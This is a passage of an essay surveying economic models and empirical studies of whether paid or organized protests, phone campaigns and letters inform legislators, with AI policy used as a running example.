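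An exception is a policymaker who starts out so undecided that the slightest evidence would sway her. People then have a reason to base their decision to march on what they know, even when the turnout count is noisy, and the model always has an outcome in which protest is informative. Noise therefore does the most to keep protests from informing legislators who lean furthest from the protesters' position.

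### Why a false accusation can work

A politician can also try to create this doubt about an honest crowd, even without claiming that its members were paid. According to Ekmekci and Lauermann, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, tried to undermine the Gezi Park protests by calling the participants "çapulcu", or looters with nothing else to do.

Suppose that 11,000 people march for an AI bill, none of them paid, but an opponent claims that a company paid 2,000 of them. If a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true, the odds in favor of broad concern fall from 55 to 1 to just under 8 to 1. If she thinks there is a 50% chance, she can learn nothing from the turnout, because 11,000 is midway between the 12,000 she would expect if concern were broad and nobody were paid and the 10,000 she would expect if concern were narrow and 2,000 marchers were paid.

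She needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 to 1 to move from odds of four to one against broad concern to nine to one in favor. If there is even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the claim is true, the ratio is only about 35 to 1.

The claim that protesters were paid is itself cheap talk. An opponent of the bill would gladly make it whether or not it was true, so a careful legislator shouldn't change her mind much on hearing it. Her suspicion should depend mainly on how often sponsors actually pay crowds. A company caught hiring marchers therefore also hurts honest protesters, including those on the other side of the issue, because it makes later accusations against them easier to believe.

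Falsely accusing protesters of being paid may also help make the accusation true. People who expect the legislator to dismiss them as paid have less reason to give up an afternoon. If they stay home, people who would have come for any cause make up a larger share of the remaining crowd.

### Correcting for the better-organized side

*A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) implies that the more active side of an issue gains no systematic advantage over policy, even if it has better organizers. In the model, people can act in support of the status quo, act against it, or abstain. A rational policymaker knows which side finds it easier to turn out and allows for this when she interprets each side's turnout.

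Suppose supporters of an AI bill have ten paid organizers and opponents have only a mailing list, so a legislator expects 10,000 people at the march for the bill and 500 at the march against it. If 9,000 and 700 come, the turnout is probably bad news for the bill, even though nearly thirteen times as many people marched for it as against it.

This neutrality result is a good reply to the complaint that organizing is unfair in itself, but it holds only if the legislator knows how large each side's advantage is. If a trade association secretly brought 300 of the 700 opponents, she would mistake the turnout it had bought for unexpectedly strong opposition.

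A policymaker could correct for hidden sponsors on average, but she would still misjudge individual protests. Suppose half of all protests include 2,000 secretly paid marchers and she can't tell which half. If she subtracts 1,000 from every crowd, she underestimates each honest one by 1,000 and overestimates each padded one by the same amount. This helps the sponsors who pay marchers and hurts the honest organizers.

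### Comparing notes

Organizers can also make marchers better informed. Battaglini and colleagues show that if residents share what they know in large enough groups before deciding whether to march, the march can inform the council even if it otherwise would have conveyed nothing.

In the town, the smallest group that would ever stay at home has four people. A crowd at the tipping point implies 9 to 1 in favor of a leak, and three neighbors who had all smelled nothing would have evidence of only 8 to 1 against one, which is too little to outweigh it.

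Groups of four are still not very informative, because the whole group marches if even one member has smelled solvent. About 99 percent of these groups march if the plant is leaking, and 80 percent march if it is not. A group of ten marches only if at least four members have smelled solvent, so 98 percent march if there is a leak and 44 percent if there is not.

Larger groups still leave the council with fewer separate pieces of evidence. If an organizer joined everyone into one group, the council would be hearing from a single well-informed lobbyist. Battaglini and Bénabou's *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination* models a similar case, in which several lobbyists or unions share information and coordinate their actions. In the model, their activism conveys useful information but always reduces social welfare. Keeping the groups independent doesn't guarantee a better result. In one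 outcome the paper describes, groups lobby even when the facts don't warrant it, and the policymaker reacts only if all of them lobby.

Information sharing is the reply to the problem of organized protest that depends least on the legislator knowing who pays. If neighbors meet to share what they know, it hardly matters who rents the hall. But if a company rents it and also chooses the speakers, the neighbors may go home with the company's evidence instead of one another's. The legislator also needs to know roughly how many separate groups the marchers belong to, or she will count the same evidence many times.

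### What a sponsor's spending can show

A sponsor's willingness to spend money can also be a signal. *Information, Access and Contributions* (Lohmann 1993) models interest groups that give money to a policymaker to be heard. Groups whose interests match those of her constituents get access free and report truthfully, while groups whose interests conflict with her constituents' have to pay, because a contribution makes their report more credible. By considering the reports together with the contributions, the policymaker learns everything the groups know. The contributions are small compared with what the groups stand to gain, since each group would prefer that others paid.

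In that model, the policymaker receives the money, so she knows who paid and how much. A company that secretly finances a crowd cannot gain credibility from its spending in the same way, because the policymaker does not know about it.

Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) makes a related argument about groups that mobilize the public to influence Congress. It distinguishes an issue's popularity from its salience, which is how much people care about it at a given time and is closely related to intensity. Policymakers usually have a fair idea of what people think about an issue but are less sure how much they care, so a group that gets constituents to write or march can tell them something new.

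Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers, on issues from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor, and compared the groups' positions with public opinion data. Group leaders most often appealed to the public when they thought their position was already popular, though there were important exceptions. Kollman's book concludes that groups were taking advantage of existing preferences, not trying to create the appearance of support. Kollman's dissertation, *Outside lobbying*, likewise concludes that appeals to the public are "not just a set of noisy signals or recruiting calls".

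These findings count against the idea that professional mobilization is always deceptive, but they describe groups that were willing to discuss their tactics with a political scientist in the 1990s. In a review of *Outside Lobbying*, the political scientist Gary McKissick also pointed out that the model assumes lobbying reveals an issue's salience without changing it. Kollman acknowledged that this was unrealistic, since a campaign may make people care more about an issue, and may be intended to.

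How serious this is depends on what the legislator wants to know. If an advertising campaign persuades her constituents to base their votes on AI, their concern is real for her purposes even though somebody paid to arouse it, provided it lasts until the election. But she can't learn from the letters how concerned they would be without the campaign.

She would also learn more if she knew the campaign's budget. A thousand letters might come from 10,000 phone calls, which would mean one in ten people called was willing to write, or from 100,000, which would mean one in a hundred was.

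### Secret subsidies and open ones

Lyon and Maxwell built a formal model of a company paying somebody else to lobby. In it, an official sets the rules for a new factory, the company wants loose rules, and an interest group knows how harmful the factory will be.

Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and the official wants the strictness of the rules to match it. A local business group always wants the rules two points looser than the official does. Its loss is the square of the distance between the rules it wants and the rules it gets. If lobbying were free, the group would say the harm was 4 in either case, so the official would ignore it and set the rules at 5.

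Suppose lobbying costs the group 6 units. If the harm is 4, the group wants rules of 2. Persuading the official to set them at 4 instead of 6 cuts its loss from 16 to 4, which is worth the cost. If the harm is 6, the group wants rules of 4, and lobbying would only cut its loss from 4 to zero. The group therefore lobbies only when the harm is low, and an official who understands this can set the right rules every time.

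The company can't persuade the official directly, because it would ask for loose rules however harmful the factory was. But if the company knows the harm is 6, it can secretly give the business group slightly more than 2 units, and the group will lobby anyway. The subsidy can be small because the group also gains from looser rules. An official who suspects nothing sets the rules at 4 when they should be 6. An official who expects such subsidies sets the rules at 5 whenever the group lobbies, and is wrong by one point whether the harm is high or low.

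The official can audit lobbyists for hidden payments. In one outcome of the model, she audits enough of them to make secret subsidies unprofitable. In another, that much auditing would be too expensive, so she tolerates some subsidies. Lyon and Maxwell show that in either case she would be better off if the law made companies disclose their spending on astroturf. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 contained such a requirement, but it was dropped in committee.

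Disclosure does not help against the strategy that Lyon and Maxwell call a bear hug, in which the company publicly pays a group, possibly one of its opponents, either to lobby no matter how harmful the factory is or never to lobby. The official can then learn nothing about the harm from the group's behavior, so she sets the rules at 5. The company gains because each extra point of strictness costs it more than the last, so a certain 5 costs it less on average than an even chance of 4 or 6. Lyon and Maxwell mention Shell as a real example of a company subsidizing its critics. Shell gave environmental groups space in its educational materials after they had stopped it from disposing of an oil storage platform at sea.

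An organizer who openly pays everyone at a march has the same effect. The legislator can learn exactly how much the organizer paid and still not know who would have come without the money.

Bear hugs are hard to sustain. If the company and the group both want loose rules and later learn that the harm is low, they may prefer to cancel the contract so that the group's lobbying becomes credible again. An agreement with an opponent is more durable, because the two sides want different rules. The company must also pay before it knows how harmful the factory will be. If it paid only when the harm was high, the official could infer the harm from the payment.

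## Experiments on politicians, participants and the public

Signaling models assume that people decide whether to march partly because of what they know or how much they care, and that legislators draw sensible conclusions from the turnout. Experiments can test these assumptions separately. Researchers have paid volunteers to play simplified protest games, told students how many of their classmates planned to march, shown politicians altered news reports, and arranged for constituents to phone some legislators and not others. No single experiment tests the whole process, from a citizen's private concern to a legislator's vote.

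### A protest game played for money

Battaglini and colleagues tested their theory on 177 people in a laboratory at New York University and 721 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A computer picked one of two jars at random. The gold jar held 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and the silver jar held the reverse. Each player acting as a citizen saw one ball from the chosen jar, then decided whether to send the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar." Players acting as policymakers saw only how many citizens had sent the message, then chose a jar.

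Everyone earned more if the policymaker chose the right jar, but the researchers varied how much more. In the low-conflict version, the two sides wanted nearly the same thing. The policymaker did best to choose gold once the odds in its favor reached 1.1 to 1, and citizens wanted gold even at slightly worse than even odds. In the high-conflict version, correctly choosing silver earned the policymaker $8 and citizens $1, while correctly choosing gold earned the policymaker $1 and citizens $18. A wrong choice cost everyone $2. The policymaker now did best to choose gold only if the odds in its favor were at least 3.3 to 1, but citizens wanted gold unless the odds against it were nearly 7 to 1.

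Seeing one ball changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so in theory citizens in a conflict this large should send messages at the same rate whichever ball they saw, which would make the messages worthless. The laboratory players still sent them at different rates depending on the ball.

| Ball the citizen saw | Sent the message, low conflict | Sent the message, high conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 89% | 83% |
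| Silver | 15% | 35% |

The online players behaved similarly. In both places, the higher conflict mainly affected people who had seen a silver ball. More than a third of them protested anyway, which corresponds to residents with clean tap water marching against the chemical plant.

This made the signal too weak to act on in the high-conflict game. If a policymaker knows the rates in the table and all five citizens send the message, the odds in favor of gold are still only about 2.3 to 1. That is less than she needs, so she should choose silver. If she could have seen the balls herself, four gold ones out of five would have convinced her. In the low-conflict game, three messages out of five are enough for her to choose gold.

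The policymakers in the experiment paid less attention to messages when conflict was high, but they didn't ignore them. In the laboratory, they became more likely to choose gold as the number of messages rose from three to five. Battaglini and colleagues also measured how often policymakers chose the jar they would have chosen had they seen every ball. High conflict significantly reduced this rate online, but the difference in the laboratory was small enough to be due to chance. By the same measure, policymakers did no better with fifty citizens than with five.

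Players in other experiments of this kind have also told the truth more often than theory predicts. Some may prefer to be truthful, or put too much trust in the one ball they saw. They may also struggle to work out when their own message would make a difference, the calculation that leads citizens in the theory to disregard what they know. Real protesters are unlikely to do that calculation either, so conflict between citizens and a policymaker probably makes a protest less informative more often than it makes it completely uninformative.

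Battaglini and colleagues then let citizens in the high-conflict game see the balls of everyone in their group of five. The theory predicts that sharing information makes protest informative again, and the citizens' messages did follow their group's evidence more closely. However, policymakers responded significantly more to the messages only in the laboratory, and made significantly better choices only online. The experiment shared information automatically and accurately, whereas a real protester's friends may pass on rumors or keep quiet about evidence that doesn't suit them.

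Sending a message was free in every version, so the experiment tests the theory's claims about conflict but not its claims about cost. To test whether a cost would have made the signal credible, the researchers would have had to charge for the message and see whether people with silver balls stopped sending it.

### Deciding whether to march

Participants in the jar game didn't have to leave home, but *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied a real march in Hong Kong, where supporters of democracy demonstrated every year on July 1, the anniversary of the territory's return to Chinese rule. The researchers wanted to know whether people become more or less willing to march when they expect a larger crowd. They should become less willing if they free-ride on other marchers, and more willing if they feel safer or enjoy themselves more in a large crowd.

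A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many of the other students surveyed planned to. The researchers paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17 percent of the students said they would or probably would go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and asked everyone to predict how many would actually attend. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. 1,234 students answered all three surveys.

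After learning the true figure, students who had guessed too low raised their predictions of actual attendance by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5. Their own attendance moved in the opposite direction from their predictions.

| First guess about classmates' plans | Learned the true figure? | Students | Share who marched |
|---|---|---|---|
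| Too low | No | 288 | 3.5% |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 1.4% |
| Too high | No | 113 | 0.9% |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 7.3% |

Expecting a larger turnout made students less likely to march, as the free-rider argument predicts. The result is hard to explain as a response to the movement's popularity, because learning that the movement was more popular than they had thought should have made students keener to join.

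These percentages are based on small numbers. Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and among those who had guessed too high, 18 marchers had learned the true figure and one had not. Cantoni and colleagues reassigned the students at random 10,000 times in a simulation and found that chance was unlikely to produce such a pattern. The evidence that students who had guessed too low became less likely to march after learning the true figure is statistically weaker than the evidence that those who had guessed too high became more likely to. Students reported their own attendance, though a separate test suggested that they would answer questions about nonviolent opposition honestly.

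Free riding is not the only possible explanation. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Some may have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which is easier in a small crowd. Cantoni and colleagues expect to find the same pattern mostly in long-running movements under partly democratic governments. When a single protest may bring down a dictator, people may be more willing to join a crowd they expect to be large.

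Organizers who forecast a huge crowd risk disappointing legislators and, if the result holds for other movements, may also keep some supporters at home. A legislator inferring concern from turnout would then have to know how large a crowd potential marchers had expected, which is one more source of noise.

The students' plans also illustrate the difference between cheap talk and a costly signal. Seventeen percent said they would probably march, more than five times the 3 percent who did. Part of the gap may be due to news on the morning of the march that a bookseller whom Chinese authorities had detained would not lead it as planned because he feared for his safety.

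Paying people to attend one protest can also raise attendance at later ones. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest against the authorities. The students who attended because of the incentive were more likely to attend again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Even a legislator who could discount the marchers paid this year would therefore struggle to discount those who came unpaid because they had been paid the year before.

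### What politicians notice in a demonstration

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested whether politicians pay attention to protesters. In spring 2015, researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians, including six party leaders and twelve ministers, in their offices. They showed each politician two television news reports, each about a minute long, of a demonstration in Brussels for a fairer and faster asylum procedure. The politicians knew the reports were fictional, but the reports looked like ordinary news from the public broadcaster.

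The researchers produced 32 versions of the report to test the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that protesters influence people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

The versions of the video varied the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters marched calmly, like respectable citizens, while in the contrasting version some broke shop windows and the police made arrests. United protesters had one clear demand about asylum, while in the contrasting version some were marching for peace in Syria. The voiceover reported either about 500 participants, far fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, far more than expected. The march was either a single event with nothing planned afterwards, or, to show commitment, the second in ten days with another to follow the next week. The pictures changed with the words, so an uncommitted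 demonstrator stood with hands in pockets and a committed one shook a fist.

After each report, the politicians rated their interest in the protest, how much they agreed with it, and what they might do about it, such as taking a public stance or asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each quality added to these ratings, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Quality | Importance of the issue | Agreement with protesters | Intention to act |
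|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Numbers and unity had statistically significant effects on all three ratings. Worthiness affected only agreement. Commitment had no significant effect at the usual 5 percent level, though its effect on importance came close.

Signaling theory predicts the effect of numbers, but the larger crowd in the news reports was also a surprise, which matters in Lohmann's account. The experiment can't separate the effect of the crowd's size from the effect of the surprise.

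The signaling models usually assume that everyone at a march has come about the same question, so unity plays little part in them. But if some of the 5,000 people came about Syria and a politician doesn't know how many, the turnout is a noisier measure of concern about asylum. Wouters and Walgrave also suggest that a united crowd looks better organized and so more able to mobilize against her. A march about AI would have the same problem if some people wanted a ban on advanced systems, others wanted payment for artists and others opposed a local data center.

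All four qualities together raised agreement from 5.3 to 6.4 and the intention to act from 4.2 to 5.3. The politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. Wouters and Walgrave's statistical model predicts that the politician whose background and opinions were most favorable to asylum seekers would rate the importance of the issue at 9.4, and that the one whose were least favorable would rate it at 3.0. But a large crowd slightly moved both friendly and hostile politicians, and Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the demonstrators' behavior affected the friendly ones more.

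These are also the effects of a single news report about asylum, on which most politicians already had firm views. Wouters and Walgrave suggest that protests about a newer issue might have more influence because fewer politicians have made up their minds. AI policy in 2026 is probably still closer to that situation than asylum was in 2015.

### Why commitment mattered little

The weak effect of commitment is limited evidence against the signaling theory, because the experiment did not vary how much each demonstrator gave up. Commitment looks like the quality closest to cost, so one might expect it to have the largest effect if costly protest persuades legislators. But in every version people marched through Brussels on one day, and the versions did not differ in whether demonstrators lost wages, traveled overnight or risked their jobs. The shop windows and arrests changed the risk to some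 demonstrators, but they also made the crowd look less respectable.

Announcing another demonstration for next week is weak evidence of public concern, since organizers can do so whether or not anybody will come. The earlier march in Antwerp is better evidence because people attended it. Still, a politician who has just seen a march may learn little more about public concern from hearing about one held ten days earlier, particularly if the same people went to both.

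The estimates are also too imprecise to show that commitment mattered less than numbers. The estimated effect on importance was 0.18 points for commitment and 0.35 for numbers, each with a margin of error of about 0.19. When the researchers looked separately at the importance rating's two questions, commitment made politicians significantly more likely to say they would mention the demonstration to colleagues, but it had no clear effect on their own interest.

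A direct test would give politicians reports of protests that were the same size but differed in how much the marchers had sacrificed to attend. One report could say that most of the 5,000 marchers had taken an unpaid day off and traveled for six hours, and another that they had walked over from their offices at lunchtime. If politicians reacted the same way to both, that would seriously undermine the claim that they take protesters' sacrifices into account.

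### Later experiments in Belgium and Sweden

Politicians who are closer to a protest may react to it differently. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) asked 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels to imagine a protest about affordable housing in their own municipality. The description put the crowd at either 10 or 500 people. Either the protesters chanted peacefully, or a few of them were squatting in an empty house and disturbing the neighbors. Their demand was either to resolve the housing crisis or to convert a vacant office building into homes.

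The politicians rated how likely they were to listen to the protesters, offer them a meeting and raise the issue within their party. Peaceful behavior raised the combined score by 0.25 points. Neither the size of the crowd nor the more practical demand had a significant effect on it. But a crowd of 500 made politicians more likely to discuss housing with party colleagues, less likely to ignore the protest and more likely to want the police there.

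This only partly contradicts the earlier Belgian result. The larger crowd in Leuschner's experiment, 500 people, was the same size as the smaller one in Wouters and Walgrave's, though that would be an extraordinary turnout in most Flemish towns. Meeting ten people is also easier than meeting 500, so the larger crowd may have persuaded politicians that the issue mattered while making a personal meeting seem impractical. The larger crowd did increase the response that best shows whether politicians had learned something about voters, which was raising the issue within the party.

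Leuschner also asked the Belgian politicians what share of the protesters they thought had voted for them. The average answer was 29 percent, and it varied little with crowd size. At that share, a crowd of 10 would include about three of a politician's voters and a crowd of 500 would include 145, so a politician counting votes should have cared much more about the larger crowd.

Politicians' sympathy with the protesters made a large difference in Sweden. In *Asymmetric Responsiveness*, Leuschner (2024) described a peaceful protest of 100 people about school budgets to 1,124 local politicians. Some read that the protesters opposed school choice and wanted more money for public schools, a left-wing demand in Sweden. Others read that they wanted more choice and more money for independent schools, a right-wing demand. Leuschner also varied the protesters' age and gender, and whether their neighborhood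 was mostly immigrant or mostly native Swedish.

The politicians responded more to protesters who shared their politics, by an estimated 1.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The effects of sharing the protesters' age, gender or background were between 0.06 and 0.19 points, and none was statistically significant. Left-wing politicians distinguished most sharply between the two demands. Right-wing politicians responded less to protests, even right-wing ones, apparently because more of them thought protest was not useful for making political decisions.

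The Swedish experiment comes closer than the Belgian ones to testing Gause's argument that legislators should give more weight to protesters for whom marching is harder. Leuschner predicted that women, who are underrepresented in politics, would be more aware of how hard protesting is for other underrepresented people, and so would respond more than men to protesters from an immigrant neighborhood. They did not, but this is weak evidence against Gause because the description never mentioned what anyone had given up to attend. Politicians would have had to infer it from the neighborhood.

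Legislators looking for support for things they already want to do could explain the importance of shared politics at least as well as legislators trying to learn what voters think. A left-wing politician trying to learn about public opinion might find a crowd demanding a right-wing policy more useful than a left-wing one, because it would tell her something she was less likely to have heard from her own supporters. But she also has a good reason to respond to protesters on her own side, since they are more likely to vote for her.

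Another weakness of all three experiments is that the politicians only said what they might do, without having to do it, and some may have wanted to appear willing to listen.

### Phone calls, emails and recorded votes

The political scientist Daniel Bergan avoided this problem by measuring votes. In New Hampshire, Bergan randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails from volunteers asking them to support a bill. Bergan and Richard Cole later did the same in Michigan with phone calls from legislators' constituents. Because the legislators were chosen at random, any consistent difference in voting afterwards must be due to the messages.

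*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that recommends contacting legislators as a low-effort form of advocacy, reports that a campaign in New Hampshire that sent legislators about three messages each raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. The effect in Michigan was 12 points. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the Michigan effect did not depend on a legislator's party or gender or on how competitive the district was.

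A handful of messages appeared to move votes, which is a large effect given that an email or a phone call takes a few minutes, much less than a march. One explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from anyone about most bills, so even three messages come as a surprise. Three more would probably achieve little on a bill that had already brought in thousands.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether more messages have more influence. Bergan and Cole arranged for legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, but Michigan has only 148 legislators, too few to detect differences between these groups. If 22 calls worked as well as 65, legislators may have treated the calls as a reminder that the bill existed. If 65 worked much better, they were probably using the number of calls to judge how much constituents cared. This matters for protest because a large march should have little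 advantage over a small one if both serve mainly as reminders.

The random assignment also shows how easily organizers can mislead a legislator. The constituents who called were real, but the researchers had chosen at random which legislators would receive calls, so those legislators did not, on average, represent more concerned districts than the others. A legislator would have been wrong to infer from the calls that her district cared more about the bill than her colleagues' districts did, and the mistake might have changed her vote. Legislators targeted by professional mobilization are ordinarily in the same position, since the messages come from real people but consultants decide which districts to call.

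### Machine-written letters and exposed astroturf

Bergan's campaigns still needed people to write or phone. In a field experiment described in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could do the writing. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and the others by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The response rates differed by only about two percentage points. If legislators' offices could recognize the machine-written emails, they should have answered far fewer of them.

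Replying to a letter commits a legislator to much less than a vote does, and an office may answer a letter it suspects is fake because answering is easier than checking. But the result suggests that legislators could not tell from a letter's quality whether a constituent had spent an evening on it. GPT-3's successors write much better, and campaigns have since used AI to produce comments to public officials in bulk. A well-argued letter used to show that somebody had taken the trouble to write it, but now it may take no more effort than a click on a petition, so a legislator needs other evidence that a concerned constituent sent it.

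Walker and Andrew Le's *Poisoning the Well* (2023) used survey experiments on members of the public to test whether exposing an astroturf campaign also damages honest groups. The exposure reduced people's trust in other advocacy groups too.

The experiments measured the public's trust. Legislators may react differently, because they deal with lobbyists all the time.

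## Evidence from votes and elections after real protests

A recorded vote in Congress commits a politician more than an answer in an experiment does, because opponents can cite the vote at the next election. Several researchers have therefore studied how legislators and their constituents voted after real protests.

These studies have a weakness that experiments avoid. The concern that brings people to march also reaches legislators through polls, letters and party colleagues, so a legislator who votes the way the marchers wanted might have done so without the march.

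### Roll-call votes and protesters' resources

Gause tested the claim that legislators do more for protesters who find it harder to protest. She compared protests reported in the *New York Times* with roll-call votes, which record each member's position, from the three Congresses that sat between 1991 and early 1997. The protests were about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties, a category that includes abortion, gay rights, disability rights and hate crimes.

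Newspaper reports rarely include what each marcher gave up to attend, so Gause used traits that tend to make protesting harder, such as having a low income, belonging to a racial or ethnic minority, or lacking a formal interest group's support.

Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of people who had protested than of people who had not, and more likely to support protesters with few resources than better-resourced ones. Schmidt, in *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, gives figures from Gause's later book. Legislators were 46 percent more likely to support the demands of Black protesters, and 40 percent more likely to support those of Latino protesters, than those of white protesters. They were 32 percent more likely to support low-income protesters than those with higher incomes. If these are relative increases, a legislator who sided with white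 protesters half the time would side with Black protesters 73 percent of the time.

The statistical models in the book control for public opinion, party and legislators' own preferences. Gause (2022), in *The Limits of Costly Protest*, also found that legislators' party, race and risk of losing the next election affected how strongly they favored low-resource protesters, but seldom reversed the pattern.

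The theory of costly signals predicts these results, but other explanations also fit them. One is that the groups protested about different issues. Among the demands that Congress voted on, those of poor protesters concerned only Latino civil rights and disability rights, while the largest category among other protesters was abortion. A member of Congress may find it easier to vote for disability rights than to change sides on abortion, regardless of who is protesting.

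The choice of newspaper could also matter. Editors might cover a modest march by a well-known organization but a march of farmworkers only if it was unusually large. The data would then include only the largest low-resource protests, and legislators might have responded to their size.

A third possibility is that people with few resources are more selective about when they protest. Someone who loses a day's pay by marching must either care a great deal or think the march has a good chance of working. If poorer groups protest mainly when Congress is already inclined to support them, they will seem to have more influence even if legislators ignore them. Gause's controls reduce this problem, but protesters may know things about a bill's prospects that no control variable captures.

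A favorable vote also doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Gause told Schmidt that after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, some legislators tried to respond to the demonstrations but were hindered by police unions and institutional rules.

### Clear demands and legislative attention

Legislators have to take up an issue before they can vote on it. In *Loud and Clear*, Fassiotto and Soule (2017) studied women's protests in the United States from 1961 to 1995 and the attention that Congress gave to their concerns. They confirmed earlier findings that stronger protest signals have more effect, and also found that protests with a clear, focused message were more likely to influence Congress than protests with an unfocused one.

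This agrees with the Belgian experiment in which politicians responded more to united demonstrators. But Congress may also have helped make the demands clear. When a committee is considering an equal pay bill, organizers have something specific to ask for, and legislators are already paying attention to the issue. The Belgian experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers controlled how united the protesters looked.

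In *The public, the protester, and the bill*, Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) tested whether polls and protests predicted changes in which issues legislators passed laws about, using data from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1974 to 2011. For each of twelve issues, such as health and immigration, they calculated the share of each year's new laws that dealt with it, the share of protests that were about it, and the share of survey respondents who called it the country's most important problem.

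In one study, increases in public concern, as measured by polls, were followed by more laws on an issue, but protests generally were not. If the share of people naming an issue was ten percentage points higher in one year, the issue's share of new laws grew by about 0.6 points more in the next. If the extra concern lasted, the total increase would be about 2 points. The estimated effect of protest was slightly negative but small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error also included a positive effect more than half as large as that of polls, so the study can't rule out that protest has some influence.

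The study by Bernardi and colleagues is also a poor test of signaling theory. They counted protests, so a picket of fifty people had the same weight as a march of half a million. They didn't measure what people gave up to attend, or whether more came than expected. And because they looked for effects in the topics of new laws, protesters who stopped a bill they disliked would seem to have failed.

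Protest might also affect legislators indirectly, by changing public opinion. Suppose a march leads more voters to tell pollsters that housing is the country's main problem, and parliament then passes a housing law. In a statistical model that includes both the march and the poll, the whole effect may appear to come from the poll. Bernardi and colleagues themselves suggest that protest may influence legislators in these two steps.

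They also tested whether protest makes legislators respond more to the public's priorities, as signaling theory suggests. They found no clear effect across all twelve issues combined, but did find one for education, housing and unemployment when they tested each issue separately. Protest also had a direct positive effect on laws about social welfare and a small negative one on laws about defense. With two tests on each of twelve issues, about one such result would be expected by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all five, though it could explain any one of them.

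Bernardi and colleagues studied which subjects legislators passed laws about, while Gause studied which side legislators took once an issue came to a vote. Protest could affect how legislators vote without affecting which subjects they pass laws about, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Tea Party rallies in the rain

In all three studies, people chose when and where to protest, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the protests from the effects of whatever caused them. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to address this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?*. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative and libertarian movement that formed in opposition to the US government's response to the 2008 financial crisis.

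The Tea Party movement held its first large national protest on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing federal income tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. The organizers had chosen the date for its meaning, so they could not postpone a rally because of rain.

Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. Some counties are usually wetter than others, so they controlled for how often it rains in each county in April, as well as for region, population, income, race and past election results. The wet and dry counties had voted similarly before the rallies. In 2008, for example, Republicans won 50.4 percent of the vote for the House of Representatives in the wet counties and 51.8 percent in the dry ones.

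Rain roughly halved attendance. The table shows how much higher each figure was where it stayed dry, per 100,000 residents.

| Outcome | Extra in dry counties | Average in all counties |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters at the 2009 rallies | 82 | 161 |
| Protesters at the 2010 rallies | 65 | 70 |
| Local organizers listed online in 2010 | 8 | 58 |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010 | 1,040 | 14,970 |
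| Democratic votes for the House in 2010 | 140 (may be chance) | 12,760 |

Counties with dry weather on the afternoon of the 2009 rallies had many more people at the rallies a year later than rainy counties did. People in the dry counties also gave about 14 percent more in 2010 to a political committee that raised money for the movement. The Republican share of the vote in that year's election was about 1.6 percentage points higher in the dry counties.

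Dividing the extra Republican votes by the extra protesters gives about 12 votes per extra protester, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21. This figure is less certain than the comparison of wet and dry counties, because rain can affect votes in ways other than reducing the number of protesters. People who stood in the rain may have gone home less enthusiastic, and newspapers in places where it rained ran fewer articles about the Tea Party that week.

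Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively. The American Conservative Union rates each member from 0 to 100 by how often they take the conservative side in selected votes. In 2009, representatives of dry districts scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher than those of wet ones, depending on which members Madestam and colleagues included. In 2010 the difference was 3.2 to 4.3 points, or about one extra conservative vote out of 24. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was about 85 points.

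Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the 2010 election. But only about a dozen Democrats in the data retired, so a few personal decisions could have produced much of this effect.

Weather covers large areas, so thousands of counties amount to fewer independent tests. If a storm crossed several states that were becoming more Democratic for other reasons, rain would appear to have hurt the Tea Party. Madestam and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected the rallies. Rainfall on only 1 percent of those days was associated with as large a difference in attendance, in either direction, as rainfall on the day of the rallies. The figure was about 9 percent for both the Republican vote share and the 2010 conservative ratings.

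The individual results on elections and voting in Congress are therefore weaker than the result on attendance. All the outcomes together make a stronger case, because nearly all of them point the same way. Fewer than 3 percent of the other days produced a combined effect as large.

### What representatives could have learned from a dry rally

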